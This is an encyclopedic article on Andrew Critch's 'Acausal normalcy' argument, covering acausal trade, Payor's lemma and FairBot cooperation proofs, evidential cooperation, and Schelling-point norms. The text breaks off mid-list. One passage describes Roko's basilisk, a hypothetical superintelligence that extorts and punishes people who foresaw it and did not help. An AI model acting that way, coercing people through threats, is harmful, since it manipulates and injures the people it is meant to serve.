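# Acausal normalcy: Andrew Critch's argument that civilizations out of contact would share norms

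## Trade without contact, and what Critch's post set out to correct

Acausal normalcy is the thesis that civilizations that can never affect or contact one another, but can still reason about one another, would mostly settle on rules that nearly all of them could endorse. The mathematician Andrew Critch (2023) argued for it in *Acausal normalcy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. He expects respect for boundaries to rank high among those rules and many of them to look familiar, such as asking before entering someone's home and not telling a trusting person falsehoods. Critch was arguing against the usual way of thinking about acausal trade, an idea from decision theory that LessWrong's users had discussed for more than a decade and that some had come to fear.

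### How a trade can work without contact

An acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. In Critch's example, civilization A cares about animal welfare and civilization B cares about beautiful paperclips. They cannot exchange signals, perhaps because they are too far apart for light to ever travel between them. A still makes some paperclips, and B ensures that some animals live happy lives. Neither will ever see what the other has done, but each does its part because it predicts that the other will too.

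The LessWrong wiki's entry *Acausal Trade* explains A's concern for animals it can never meet by pointing out that people already care about the suffering of strangers in distant countries, and even of people long dead. It is harder to explain why A should not keep its resources for its own animals and hope that B is generous.

That puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which two players each do better by being selfish and both do worse if both are. Suppose each civilization has one spare unit of resources. Spent at home on its own cause, the unit is worth 1 to its owner. Spent on the other's cause it is worth 3 to the other, because B happens to have good pasture and A has plenty of iron. The payoffs, with figures chosen only for illustration, are then:

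| | B helps A's cause | B keeps its unit |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps B's cause** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A keeps its unit** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A is better off by 1 if it keeps its unit, whatever B does. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their effects, and nothing A does can affect B, so under causal decision theory A should keep its unit. The same reasoning applies to B, so both keep their units and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

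The case for helping starts from the idea that A's choice may be correlated with B's even though neither causes the other. Let p be the probability that B chooses as A does, whichever way A chooses. If A helps, its expected payoff is 3p. If A keeps its unit, its expected payoff is p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Helping is better when 3p > 4 − 3p, which means p must be above two thirds. So A doesn't need to be certain that B will make the same choice, but a probability of one half is not enough.

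A high p favours helping only if B's choice varies with A's, either because the two reason alike or because B predicts A well and acts on the prediction. If A merely believes that nine civilizations in ten are generous whatever A does, it should keep its unit and accept the gift. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) pointed out that the partner's belief about what an agent will do has to depend somehow on what the agent actually does, and that how it could has long been disputed. A causal decision theorist will reject the argument at this point, however high p is.

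Those who accept it argue for it in different ways. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the word "superrationality" for the reasoning of players who assume that the others reason as they do. In his example, twenty strangers who cannot talk to each other may each ask for a billion dollars, and one of them gets it only if nobody else asks. If they all follow the same rule, the best rule is to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that somebody is paid. Gary Drescher, who developed the idea further, relied on agents similar enough that each can infer the other's conduct from its own. *Acausal Trade* sets weaker conditions for acausal trade. The parties may have different minds and goals, and neither has to know that the other exists. Each needs only to think a suitable partner probable and to scale its efforts to that probability.

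The same entry ties the idea to updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks which decision procedure would serve it best across all the situations it might land in, given that others may be able to predict that procedure. For example, one agent might have a goal that needs time and another a goal that needs space. If the first finds itself in a universe with plenty of space and little time, it can do almost nothing for its own goal but a great deal for the other's. A policy of helping there benefits the first agent if the second has the same policy in reverse. Backing out at the last moment doesn't help, because a good predictor will have foreseen it. The arrangement requires both parties to be clever enough to predict each other, and the weaker one must have something to offer that the stronger one wants.

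### Nested simulation and the basilisk

A might predict B by knowing how B's mind works, by noticing that B's mind resembles its own, or by reasoning from B's goals to what B would do. In the science-fiction version that Critch sets out to refute, A simulates B. But B's decision depends on what B expects from A, so the simulated B must simulate A, and that simulated A must simulate another B. Critch writes B(A) for B's simulation of humanity, A(B(A)) for humanity's simulation of B simulating humanity, and so on. Through these nested simulations, the two civilizations hold something like a conversation and agree on what each will do at home.

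With this picture in mind, a reader can easily imagine one particular partner who can model him in detail and takes an interest in him, and then a hostile one. In this literature, a basilisk is an imagined agent that tries to extort help by threatening those who foresee it and do not comply. The best-known version, Roko's basilisk, is named after the LessWrong user who posted it in 2010. In the story, a future superintelligence punishes people who saw that it might come into being and did nothing to bring it about. Someone who has never thought of such an agent is safe, because the threat cannot influence them. Some people therefore regarded the story itself as an information hazard, meaning information that can do harm by being known or spread.

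Raemon (2023) wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators encounter a new user who is worried about Roko's basilisk or some other acausal extortion. Other users would explain why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer would respond with an edge case the explanation had not covered.

Another commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* complained that almost everything written on the subject assumes two parties who can model each other specifically, which is a reason to distrust both pictures regardless of how frightening they are. The commenter said a real acausal trader would know only what it could infer about its partner from its general picture of the universe, including how the inhabitants of such a universe would think about acausal trade. If that is right, A has no particular B to simulate and no particular basilisk to fear,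 only a range of possible agents with many different wishes. Critch had based his post on much the same complaint three years earlier.

### The post of 3 March 2023

Critch came to the subject from the mathematics of cooperation between programs. He took his doctorate at Berkeley, worked as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and lists among his interests open-source game theory, the study of games whose players are programs that can read one another's code. Such programs are a simple, precise model of A and B's situation, because each must decide what to do by reasoning about the other, without exchanging messages. In 2019 he published a theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* on when such programs will cooperate, which he cites in the post.

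*Acausal normalcy* appeared on LessWrong at 23:34 UTC on 3 March 2023, and a minute later on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Some references wrongly give the year as 2022. The post's score is a little over 200 on LessWrong, where the moderators curated it to bring it to more readers' attention, and about 22 on the EA Forum. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, 408 people voted on LessWrong's best writing of that year, and 662 of the 6,264 posts written were nominated. *Acausal normalcy* came 52nd (it is listed as number 51 because the numbering starts from zero), two places short of the fifty posts that LessWrong displays as the best of the year. One review called the post a good contribution but disputed about half of it, which seems typical of how careful readers responded.

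Critch has four aims. The first is to dispel what he calls myths about acausal trade. The second is to show that acausal normalcy resembles normal human life more than any single acausal trade resembles human trade, and so is less likely to unsettle people who think about it. The third is to affirm that AI safety is a straightforward priority. On most views of AI risk, he says, acausal considerations matter little except as a slight extra reason to favor values such as honesty, nonviolence and mercy, and they neither solve the problem of human survival nor make it less important. Finally, he hopes that reflecting on the subject will lead people to treat each other a bit better.

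Critch says he is not an expert in moral philosophy and has not read much of it, though he thinks some recent mathematics gives him something to add. He also cautions that a few people have told him that thinking about acausal trade damaged the mental health of people they know.

Critch responds to that worry by drawing on his own work. He has thought about acausal trade a good deal and proved theorems relevant to its feasibility, and he believes that no powerful information hazard in this area survives clear and careful reasoning. He says he means this as comfort, and apologizes in case it sounds dismissive. He now thinks the distress has come more from poor framing than from the facts. In his view, people focus on the worst trades they can imagine when they should be asking which trades are healthy or normal, and this is a bad way to arrive at good trades.

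The part about framing is a conjecture. Critch has second-hand reports that people were distressed, but no comparison of people who met the subject in different framings. The little evidence about his own framing gives him little support. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* had spent a couple of days reading about these fears, including Critch's post, and reported feeling stuck and unsure of having understood it. The moderator who curated Critch's post was also unsure whether it would help people frightened by the subject. This evidence doesn't count against the claim that the hazards fail under careful reasoning, but it suggests that the claim, even if true, may be of little use to someone too anxious to reason carefully.

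A commenter who posts as Ofer objected to Critch's decision to publish. Ofer asked whether Critch had discussed it with other researchers beforehand, whether they widely agreed that open discussion of the subject does more good than harm, and whether he had considered the unilateralist's curse and the bias that might come from the prestige he stood to gain. The unilateralist's curse can arise in any group whose members can each act alone in a way that affects everybody. Suppose twenty people have each thought of the same dangerous essay, and each independently has a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 64 per cent. The usual remedy, which Ofer was asking about, is to consult the others first and give weight to their judgement.

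This worry would have more force against someone letting out a secret. By 2023 people had been writing openly about acausal trade for years (the posts that *Acausal Trade* lists go back to 2011), and Critch described no new threat. Where Ofer's question does bite is on Critch's confidence, since a person caught by the curse also sincerely believes that the essay is harmless. Whether Critch is entitled to that confidence depends on his argument, and he makes it without going through the feared scenarios one at a time. He tries to show that the usual story directs attention to the wrong thing, and he does it in three steps:

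1. Two civilizations can reach agreement far more cheaply by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other than by running nested simulations, because a proof can refer to the other side's reasoning without an endless regress.
2. A civilization does better to work out what the acausal economy would value, meaning all acausal trades taken together and what the participants as a whole would reward, than to look for a single partner, because many others will then reward it at once.
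3. The same civilizations also form an acausal society, in which each has some influence over what the whole chooses to value or tolerate, and can agree on norms against harming third parties or refuse to take part in kinds of trade it wants to discourage.

Paperclips seem a poor choice at the second step because hardly anyone wants them, and Critch thinks far more civilizations would care about other ideas that are about as simple. At the third step, the question becomes what nearly everyone could agree to, rather than what to offer a particular stranger. Critch calls the answer "normalcy" or "normativity", and he means the two ideas to support each other. A common practice stands out as the one to agree on, and agreement makes it more common. On this view, a basilisk is an unpopular member of a very large society.

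## Why Critch replaces simulation with proof

Critch's first step is the claim that proofs take less computation than nested simulations. For this, he relies on results about computer programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code.

### Copying, matching and proving

The obvious way for a program to reciprocate cooperation is to run the other player's code and do whatever it does. If A and B both work like this, A simulates B simulating A, and so on without end. Each copy must wait for the one inside it to finish, so unfinished copies accumulate until the computer, however large, runs out of memory. Programmers call this a stack overflow.

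A program can avoid the regress by comparing source code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is byte-for-byte identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, since CliqueBot would defect against it. But in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, told Daniel Filan that cooperation would break down if one program contained an extra space, or said "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Civilizations that have never been in contact would be very unlikely to match each other that exactly.

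Unlike simulation, proving something about a program doesn't require running it. A few lines of algebra show that a program for doubling whole numbers returns an even number for every one of infinitely many inputs. FairBot, the standard example of a program that uses proof, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, there is a finite proof that they will cooperate, even though making each one's choice depend on what it can prove about the other looks as circular as simulation.

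### Payor's lemma in six lines

The shortest way to see this is a lemma by James Payor, which Critch published in February 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It uses the symbol □, where □x means "x is provable" in a stated formal system, and an arrow for "if … then". Two rules govern □:

- **Necessitation:** if the system proves p, it also proves □p. The rule applies only to what the system has already proved, and a statement that merely happens to be true doesn't qualify.
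- **Distributivity:** if "p → q" is provable and p is provable, then q is provable. In symbols, □(p → q) → (□p → □q).

Payor's lemma is that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". He reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", in the narrow sense that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The lemma's assumption is then that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy.

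1. **x → (□x → x).** If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone, because once x is true, "if anything at all, then x" is true as well.
2. **□x → □(□x → x).** If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. Necessitation puts a □ in front of the whole of line 1, and distributivity moves it inside.
3. **□(□x → x) → x.** If the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. This is the assumption.
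4. **□x → x.** The group is trustworthy. Line 2 leads from □x to □(□x → x), and line 3 leads from there to x.
5. **□(□x → x).** The group is verifiably trustworthy, by necessitation from line 4.
6. **x.** The group cooperates, by lines 3 and 5.

No line of the proof requires one agent to simulate another. The sentence □x refers to a proof of x without containing one, so the reasoning can refer to itself and still end.

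Another proof shows how little nesting the lemma needs. Logicians often test statements about □ by drawing possible worlds with arrows between them, and count □x as true at a world if x is true at every world its arrows lead to. Suppose x were false at some world. By the lemma's assumption, □(□x → x) would be false there too, so an arrow must lead to a second world where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at the second world, the same argument gives an arrow from it to a third world where x is false. But □x is true at the second world, so x must be true at the third, which is a contradiction. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) analyzes a match between two programs in this way. It has to go only two worlds deep ("I imagine you imagining me, and we're done"), while the older method has to go four.

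### Three agents, and one who always defects

Critch's main use of the lemma is a theorem about groups. Let A, B and C be three agents, and let each letter also stand for the statement that the agent cooperates. Let E be the statement that all three do. Each agent cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning that if there were a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone would. Critch allows the agents to use different formal systems, but the theorem is easiest to follow if they share one. Their code is open, so the system can prove all of the following:

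- □(□E → E) → A
- □(□E → E) → B
- □(□E → E) → C

Together these amount to □(□E → E) → E. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E in place of x, so the system proves E, and all three cooperate. Critch notes that the agents could reach the same result by reasoning about one another individually. The proof would be longer, because A would have to consider what B thinks about what C thinks, and so on.

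Now suppose that C's code is just "defect". The system can prove that E is false. If it could also prove □E → E, it could prove that E has no proof. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one statement is unprovable would prove the system consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A and B therefore never find the proof they are looking for. If their rule is to defect unless they find it, they both defect, and C gains nothing from them.

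That "unless" is a separate safeguard. The theorem requires only that agents cooperate if they find the proof, but agents who also cooperated without one would be easy to exploit. The drawback is that E requires all three agents to cooperate, so a single defector also stops A and B from cooperating with each other. To avoid this, they would need a rule that covers only the two of them. In a population of civilizations large enough to include every sort of mind, a rule that requires unanimity would never lead to cooperation.

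### What the lemma adds to Löb's theorem

Before Payor's lemma, the usual tool was Löb's theorem, which states that if a system proves □x → x, then it proves x. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies it to two identical FairBots. Let x be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If x had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so □x → x is provable. By Löb's theorem, x is then provable too, and if the system proves only truths, both programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation in the proof language Lean 4, using an automated pipeline that writes the proofs for pairs of programs.

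Line 4 of Payor's proof is exactly what Löb's theorem requires, so anyone who already had the theorem could conclude x from it. Payor's route has the advantage of not needing the theorem, whose own proof uses an extra sentence that refers to itself ("if this sentence is provable, then x"). Critch counts about six lines of logic for Payor's route and about eighteen for one that begins by proving Löb's theorem.

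Payor's lemma simplifies the reasoning without changing how the agents behave. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that Payor's condition for cooperating is equivalent to the original FairBot's. By Löb's theorem, □E → E is provable exactly when E is, so agents cooperate in the same cases whether they look for a proof of □E → E or of E. Critch's case against simulation would therefore stand without Payor's lemma, though it would be harder to explain.

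Both results are about ideal agents, because □x means that a proof of x exists, however long. A real program that searched without limit would search forever against a defector, which is another form of the endless regress. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a limited version called DupocBot(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", where k limits the search. Critch's theorem of 2019, a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches, shows that a proof about a search of length k fits within k symbols once k is large enough. The proof has to mention k but not carry out the search, and writing a million takes only seven digits, so the proof grows far more slowly than the limit.

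Even so, cooperation of this kind is fragile. Abram Demski observes in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that it can succeed or fail depending on how strong a formal system each party reasons in, even if both parties are nearly certain that both systems are sound. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* gave the example of an agent that cooperates if it can prove that it can prove that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates with its own copy, and nobody can exploit it. PrudentBot is a stricter program that cooperates only with opponents it can prove would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent. The agent would defect against an unconditional defector, but PrudentBot's formal system is slightly too weak to prove it.

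Critch's group theorem allows the agents' systems to differ to some extent, as long as each one includes ordinary arithmetic. However, □E then means that all three systems prove E, so each agent's rule has to refer to the systems that the others use. Two strangers too far apart for light to travel between them would have to guess each other's systems.

### From programs to norms

Critch applies the pattern to norms, with x standing for "this norm has our support" and □ for something like "careful reflection shows that". A civilization reflects on the policy of supporting a norm if reflection confirms it. If reflection also confirms the policy, the civilization supports the norm. He says that such reasoning can finish without an infinite regress "in exactly the same way" as the lemma.

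This answers the charge of circularity, because the lemma shows that a rule can refer to its own acceptance without looping forever. The lemma doesn't show that anyone follows such a rule. It starts from agents who already fit the pattern □(□x → x) → x and derives what they will do. A civilization that keeps its resources whatever it can prove about its neighbours doesn't fit the pattern, and the lemma gives it no reason to change. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* makes a similar point about programs. When players can read each other's code, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by switching programs alone, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

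The lemma also cannot choose between norms. Critch's post does not discuss this difficulty, but it follows from the logic. Let x be "everyone drives on the left" and y be "everyone drives on the right", and suppose the system can prove that x and y are not both true. If drivers fitted Payor's pattern for both x and y, the system would prove both, and therefore a contradiction. In a consistent system, then, drivers can fit the pattern for at most one of them. Something else has to settle which one before the lemma applies, such as history, a coin toss or some feature that makes one side stand out. Demski identifies the same gap when he notes that Critch's strategy is a fixed one for a known game, which requires a definition of "cooperation" in advance. The prisoner's dilemma comes with that definition, but civilizations deciding how to treat each other have to find one, which is most of their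 task.

The x in the lemma doesn't have to be good, either. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* warned that the habit of bringing about whatever one comes to believe in is "harmful fatalism" when the outcome is bad. If each member of a group would join a riot after verifying that the group was ready to riot, the six-line proof shows that there will be a riot. The commenter's answer was that people should act on a shared hope only if they endorse the outcome. That is sensible advice, but the judgement of what to endorse comes from outside the logic.

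A program in these tournaments can also read its opponent's code, while a civilization has at best a rough idea of what others are like. It would have to work with probabilities, and Demski argues that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. A forecaster can be confident that her estimates are accurate and still give rain tomorrow a low probability, so trusting one's beliefs about x is no longer enough to establish x. He thinks Payor's lemma is more promising, and LessWrong's entry *Payor's Lemma* lists a November 2023 result that extends it to one kind of probabilistic logic. But no computer could calculate the probabilities in that logic, and in 2025 Demski was still unsure how to turn the lemma into a general way of making decisions under uncertainty.

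### Whether anyone needs to simulate

A contributor to LessWrong's 2023 Review agreed with Critch that real acausal trade would mostly work by abstract reasoning, with simulation as a convenient toy model, but was "very much unconvinced" that proofs of this kind are the right mathematics for it. One reason was that searching for proofs is intractable, since a program that tried every string of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 30 would have to check about 10¹⁴⁸ strings. The other was that nobody knows a natural way to extend the results much beyond FairBots in a prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer expected some mathematical justification of superrationality to come from a different approach.

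The first reason is weaker when the proof follows a known pattern. An agent that knows Payor's lemma can write the six-line proof without searching for it, and the pipeline that Duclaux and colleagues built does something comparable for pairs of programs. The second reason is harder to answer. Demski, who is more hopeful about the lemma, left much the same problem open.

Simulations also don't have to nest endlessly. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* pointed out that when the simulated B is about to simulate A, whoever runs the simulation can supply a ready-made answer and let B continue. The commenter expected a civilization to mix simulation with reasoning, since each method probably brings diminishing returns. Simulation might also influence agents that argument alone would not. A causal decision theorist who suspects that he is the simulated copy has a causal reason to cooperate, because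 if he is, his choice affects what the simulator does.

A stub is quite close to Payor's idea. In *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the agent works out what its opponent would do, assuming there is a proof that the agent itself cooperates. That assumption takes the place of another simulation. In both cases the agent must then cooperate, because if it doesn't, the answer it supplied was false and its prediction of the opponent is useless.

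Oesterheld found a way to use nested simulations that eventually end. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 levels long on average, and about one chain in twenty goes deeper than 58. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that, so both players cooperate every time. An opponent that always defects gets cooperation only one time in twenty. With the payoffs used earlier, 4 for exploiting a helper and 1 for mutual selfishness, that opponent averages 1.15, but it would have received 3 by cooperating.

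In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer give a reason to prefer such programs. If the opponent is something like a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output, but one can still run it. A civilization is surely harder to prove things about than a neural network, but it is also far harder to run, and simulating twenty nested civilizations to settle one trade would take an enormous amount of computation. Oesterheld's program shows that mutual simulation need not go on forever, but it doesn't answer Critch's objection about how much computation simulation takes.

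Some civilizations might need neither full simulations nor formal proofs. Another commenter on *Acausal normalcy* compared the problem to predicting how people behave from knowledge of governments, cultures and economies, without modeling each person. A reader on the EA Forum wondered whether Critch had simply redescribed evidential cooperation in large worlds, an existing proposal under which agents treat their own choices as evidence of what others who reason like them will choose. That proposal doesn't require simulations either, but it does require the agents to be similar enough. A FairBot doesn't need this similarity because it reads its opponent's code.

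Discussing a later essay of his, Critch said that humanity would be less likely to face "simulation shutdown", in which whoever runs our world turns it off, if people paid some attention to moral principles that hold at every scale. A reader asked how this fitted with the 2023 post's claim that simulations take too much computation to matter much. Critch replied in 2026 that others could write proofs about humanity without simulating it, and that he thinks this has an even stronger effect, because "simulations are just a special case of proofs".

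If a program halts and uses no random numbers, a step-by-step record of its run is a proof of what it outputs, though often a very long one. A civilization that mixed simulation with argument would therefore be writing a single proof in which some steps were plain calculation. So Critch's objection to simulation is about its length, and it applies wherever a shorter proof is available.

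## How separate civilizations could arrive at the same norms

A group that fits Payor's pattern can prove that it will follow a norm, but its members must already have the same norm in mind. The rest of Critch's argument is about how civilizations that have never communicated could arrive at the same one.

### Producing what many would reward

To make a deal with one partner, A has to guess what that partner wants, and a wrong guess wastes the effort. If A instead produces something many civilizations value, it can be wrong about any one of them and the others will still reward it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a similar advantage among people who can trade in the ordinary way. Each person could fund something nobody else wants, such as simulations of themselves, and get a utility of 1. If they all agree to fund "consensium", an imaginary good that everyone values,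 each gets a utility of 1,000.

Suppose a thousand civilizations out of contact each have one spare unit of resources. A unit is worth 1 to its owner if spent at home, or 0.1 to every civilization if spent on some widely valued good. If all thousand produce the common good, each gets 100. A civilization that kept its unit while the others produced would get 100.9, so causal decision theory still recommends keeping it. But for anyone who accepts the argument from correlated choices, much less correlation is now needed. In the earlier two-party example, where a successful deal was worth 3, A's decision to help had to raise the probability of B's help by more than 33 percentage points. Here, A's decision to produce the good only has to raise the probability that each of the others does so by about one percentage point.

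All this assumes that a widely valued good exists and that A can work out what it is. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* doubted the second part, expecting acausal trade to have no high-level patterns, so that only a perfectly accurate simulation of a partner would bring the benefits of trading with it. Another reader had compared the task to predicting people from their governments and cultures, but conceded that the stronger arguments for such patterns depend on the physics of this universe and might not hold outside it. If there are no patterns, A cannot estimate what the acausal economy values as a whole, so Critch's second step fails.

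### What the whole will tolerate

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points out that when two players cooperate acausally, a third can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Critch's third step deals with such cases through refusals to trade, which he calls embargoes, and norms against harming third parties. He says these norms are as simple to write down as trades. He describes each civilization's influence over the acausal society as a kind of vote.

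Nobody will observe A's embargo, so it can matter only if others predict it. One vote among a vast number has little effect unless many civilizations reason alike and in effect vote together. The third step therefore relies on predicted or correlated choices as much as the trades did. Critch uses the idea of a vote to reassure readers who worry that acausal considerations might forbid a species from preserving itself. He says most existing species exist because they want to, so most will oppose a rule against existing.

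Critch uses Schelling points to explain how the votes come to agree. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people trying to match each other's choices without communicating settle on because it stands out. In his view, what is normal (common) creates a Schelling point for what is normative (agreed to be desirable), and vice versa. If most civilizations already ask before entering one another's territory, asking is the obvious rule to endorse, and once they endorse it, more of them will ask.

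This feedback strengthens whichever practice is ahead, whether or not it is a good one. The contributor to LessWrong's 2023 Review who doubted Critch's use of proofs gave the example of logarithmic spirals, the shape of a nautilus shell. Most civilizations might hate them for some reason to do with the wider cosmos that humans have not discovered. There would then be an acausal norm against them, and humans would not know about it.

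### The comparison with moral philosophy

Critch thinks that through moral philosophy, and to some extent theology, humanity has long been working out, very approximately, what nearly everyone in acausal society could agree is desirable. A philosopher who asks what any reflective being should do is also asking what such beings would conclude if they all asked the same question.

One critic read Critch as explaining human morality by acausal trade, and objected that ordinary trade and people's need for one another explain it better. Another reader replied that the post only draws an analogy, which is mostly right. Critch says moral philosophy is the human activity that "most closely resembles" this reasoning, and allows that many moral philosophers would reject his description of their work. But he also says that many normal human values are probably examples of norms that survive this kind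 of reflection, insofar as the reflection has shaped how people behave. He leaves open whether civilizations hold such norms because they are useful or for their own sake, and expects both.

The 2023 reviewer accepted that human ethics and acausal norms would have some parallels, since both come partly from looking for rules that benefit everyone. But human ethics also carries the biases of one species on one planet, and a philosopher cannot easily tell which of her convictions come from those biases. Critch has a partial answer to the worry that humans might miss a norm altogether. He thinks nearly everyone would also prefer a norm against making the norms impossibly hard to discover in the time allowed. Such a norm might protect a civilization that had not yet heard about the spirals, but it wouldn't help that civilization find out about them.

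### Cooperation with those who think alike

Readers on the EA Forum compared Critch's argument with evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent cooperates only with agents whose decisions correlate with its own. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduces the proposal with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while answering D adds $5 to one's own. Each person gets $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C. They learn from the letter that they think alike about such puzzles, so a person who answers C has reason to expect more of the others to do the same. Answering C is worthwhile if it raises the probability that each of the others answers C by a little over 13 percentage points.

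Oesterheld argues that the inhabitants of a large enough universe are in the same position. In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left, and could do a hundred times as much for other agents' causes as for her own. The agents she helps don't have to be able to help her, because her choice may also correlate with the choices of agents who can.

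These agents still have to settle on a compromise. Treutlein shows that they must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions to reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. They cannot discuss the weights, and putting everyone's utilities on a common scale may leave some of them worse off than having no compromise. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no deal, as a possible Schelling point. Even this compromise can break down, because a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving and making its own.

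One EA Forum reader inferred that an agent's own values should hardly influence what it does, since they are a small sample of all the values in the universe, and asked whether there is also a single best acausal normalcy. This inference makes another commenter's objection to Critch's post more pressing. The commenter asked what "normalcy" means, and whether it would count as normal for people who took these ideas seriously to end up spending most of their resources on them. In Treutlein's model with many players, what a player produces for itself in its own universe is negligible compared with what the others produce for it. Critch's examples are rules of conduct, and he doesn't discuss budgets. A civilization could follow all of these rules and still devote nearly all its resources to strangers' goals, which few people would call normal.

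A civilization also can't be sure who its partners are. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that an agent's decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. Suppose that when A decides to help others, so do 100 civilizations that share A's values and 20 that don't. With the payoffs used earlier, A's cause loses 100 units of support from the first group and gains 60 from the second. Helping benefits A's cause only if more than a quarter of the civilizations that decide as A does have values different from A's.

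Critch's acausal society can include civilizations that think differently from one another. That makes its population far larger, but he then has to explain why such different minds would pick the same norm.

### Trying to give the same answer

Critch offered an explanation in an essay called *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, published on 28 February 2026. It begins with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris during daylight the next day but haven't said where or when. In the first version, one of them has lost her phone and doesn't know whether the other has sent her the details. In the second, the networks are down all over the city, and this is what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions, but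 with more confidence in the second, where each person knows that the other is also trying to guess the place and time. In the third version, ten strangers join in and everyone tries to go where the largest group will be, which he expects to raise confidence further.

Statistics explains part of the rise. Suppose six people in ten would choose the Eiffel Tower and the rest Notre-Dame. The chance that one other person goes to the tower is 60 per cent, but the chance that most of eleven others do is about 75 per cent. If people will cross the city only when they are at least 70 per cent sure, a pair will stay at home but a group of twelve will set out.

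Critch calls the other part the Schelling participation effect. When people expect a higher turnout, they become more confident, so more of them turn up. The effect starts only if the expected turnout is high enough. If each of the twelve expected only five of the others to turn up, confidence would fall to 68 per cent and they would all stay at home. Their wish to match each other adds to the effect. Anyone who knows that the tower is slightly ahead will go there even if they prefer Notre-Dame, so a small lead becomes a large one.

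A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. The commenter also tried the puzzle on Google's Gemini, which chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Critch welcomed the example, since he had defined his terms relative to a population for this sort of reason:

- **The Schelling version of a question Q for a population P, written S(P,Q):** what would be P's most common answer regarding Q if each member answered separately, with little or no communication, and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer?
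- **The cosmic Schelling version, written C(Q):** the same question for a "cosmically general" population G, which takes in all plausible forms of intelligent civilization. In symbols, C(Q) = S(G,Q).

S(P,Q) refers to itself, since it asks for the most common answer to S(P,Q), but Q gives the respondents a starting point. In Critch's example, Q is "Is Asia big?" A person might hesitate over what "big" means but still be sure that a crowd trying to agree would say yes.

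The moral questions Critch considers have two possible answers, "good" and "bad", with all else equal. In this sense, "lying is bad" means that lying counts against a plan, though the plan may still be worth carrying out. Critch doesn't define the two words. He relies only on the observation that people tend to encourage behavior they call good and discourage behavior they call bad. If more than half of G would answer "good" to C(Q), then "good" is the cosmic Schelling answer, and only an exact tie would leave the question without one. Someone who can see arguments on both sides should therefore conclude that they don't know the answer, rather than that none exists.

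### The case against stealing

Critch's main example is stealing. He defines it as violating the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem that is capable of mutual coordination, without its permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The definition leaves out stable predation and parasitism. He argues in five steps that "bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer:

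1. **The case for "stealing is bad" is easy to make.** Anything with plans and resources needs some of them to stay where it put them. Even the chemical pathways in a bacterium must not interfere with each other too much. Most civilizations, weighted by population, would therefore develop some norm against stealing.
2. **The case for "stealing is good" is hard to make.** In a civilization that openly endorsed stealing, every part would have to guard its supplies against every other part, at great cost. The exceptions are a civilization with no internal divisions at all and one that means something else by "stealing".
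3. **The difference is easy to notice.** The first case is short and general, and very different minds could think of it independently. The second needs contrived assumptions.
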